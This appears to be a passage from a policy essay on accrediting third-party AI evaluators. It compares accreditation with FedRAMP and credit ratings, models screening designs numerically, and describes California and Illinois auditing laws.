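A small market also makes each client more important. A FedRAMP assessor that annoys one cloud company has hundreds of others to work for, while an AI evaluator that loses one of ten developers may lose access to a tenth of the field. The other developers will probably hear about it too.

AI tests also go out of date much faster than security requirements for cloud services. FedRAMP fully reassesses each assessor every two years, which would be too infrequent for checking an evaluator's elicitation but might be enough for checking its finances and computer security.

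Unlike credit ratings, AI evaluations have no settled measure of a correct result, and this is the biggest difference between them. A borrower eventually pays or defaults, so researchers can work out which agencies rated well. If an evaluator reports that a model can't help make a pathogen and no attack follows, the evaluator may have been right, or nobody may have tried. Officials could run a bad scheme for years without finding out. This weakens the argument for admitting many evaluators and relying on customers to choose the good ones, because customers can't see which evaluations were correct.

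### Designs that ease the tension

A government does not have to choose a single level of strictness for every organisation and every task.

#### Recognition by hazard

Notified bodies are again a useful model, because each is designated for only certain types of device. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for AI, with tiers of accreditation and endorsements for particular specialties.

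Governments can admit more organisations without lowering the standard by recognising competence in each hazard separately. Suppose 30 organisations each have a 50% chance of being competent in any one of four hazards, and competence in one hazard is independent of competence in the others. About two organisations would be competent in all four and could get a general licence, but about 15 would qualify in each hazard. In practice, skills such as elicitation carry over between hazards, so the difference would be smaller. The specialists would still need a lead to combine their findings.

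#### Provisional status and a supervised first evaluation

A2LA, the body that accredits FedRAMP's assessors, requires a firm to spend at least a year in its general cybersecurity inspection programme before it can be considered for FedRAMP work. Under the 2026 rules, assessors are also checked every year after they are admitted, and FedRAMP will not reinstate one whose recognition it has revoked twice (FedRAMP, 2026).

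For AI, officials could combine the two screens in the example. They would first admit about 57 applicants provisionally through the loose screen, then watch each one carry out an evaluation. If that trial were as accurate as the strict screen, about 23 competent evaluators and three incompetent ones would pass, so 89% of the final list would be competent. The government would have almost as many competent evaluators as with the strict screen alone, and fewer than half as many incompetent ones.

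The calculation assumes that the two screens make unrelated mistakes. If both reward confident presentation, the same weak firms will pass both. The trials also take up scarce specialists. At four person-weeks each, 57 trials would occupy almost six of them for a year, when the audits themselves need 30. About half the provisional evaluators would be incompetent, so officials should let them test only released models at first and shouldn't rely on a finding of "no danger" from just one of them.

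#### A second evaluator

If officials assigned two evaluators at random to the same model, the chance that both were incompetent would be about 5% on the strict list and 24% on the loose one. The loose list with two evaluators would therefore be about as safe as the strict list with one. This assumes that a competent evaluator would notice the danger and that someone would take its report seriously even if the other evaluator found nothing.

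Repeating every audit would double the number of specialists needed from 30 to 60. Repeating a quarter of the audits, chosen at random afterwards, would take only seven or eight more specialists, and evaluators wouldn't know in advance which of their results a competitor would check. The repeats would also start to build a record that the field lacks, and after a few years officials would at least know which evaluators regularly missed what others found. The developer would have to keep the tested version available and give the second team equally good access.

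#### Many advisers, few keys

Most of the danger in admitting more organisations comes from giving them access to unreleased models, so it makes sense to screen most strictly for that access. The US consortium's more than 280 members can discuss methods without any of them holding a model. Outsiders can also write tasks, translate prompts and test released models. RUSI's matrix sorts the risks by type of access, which could help officials set different requirements for organisations that only send questions to a model and those that handle its weights.

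California is about to try two ways of admitting evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law for each on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). One is open to a wide range of auditors. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which nobody can sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. Auditors must give the agency information about themselves and follow rules on independence, but the summary doesn't mention a test of skill. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors that break the law.

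The other law, SB 813, is more selective. It gives the same agency until January 2028 to set up a process for selecting and regulating independent verification organisations, which need "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the right metrics and methods. An organisation can't meet this requirement just by building a model, as it can under H.R. 9363. But the agency, with help from working groups, still has to decide what counts as demonstrating expertise.

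Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit bill into law in July 2026, and its annual audits start in 2028, a year before California's register has to open. The first mandatory audits of frontier developers may therefore come from firms that haven't been through either of California's checks. If Illinois records who did each audit and what they were later found to have missed, California's agency will have some evidence for deciding how strict to be.
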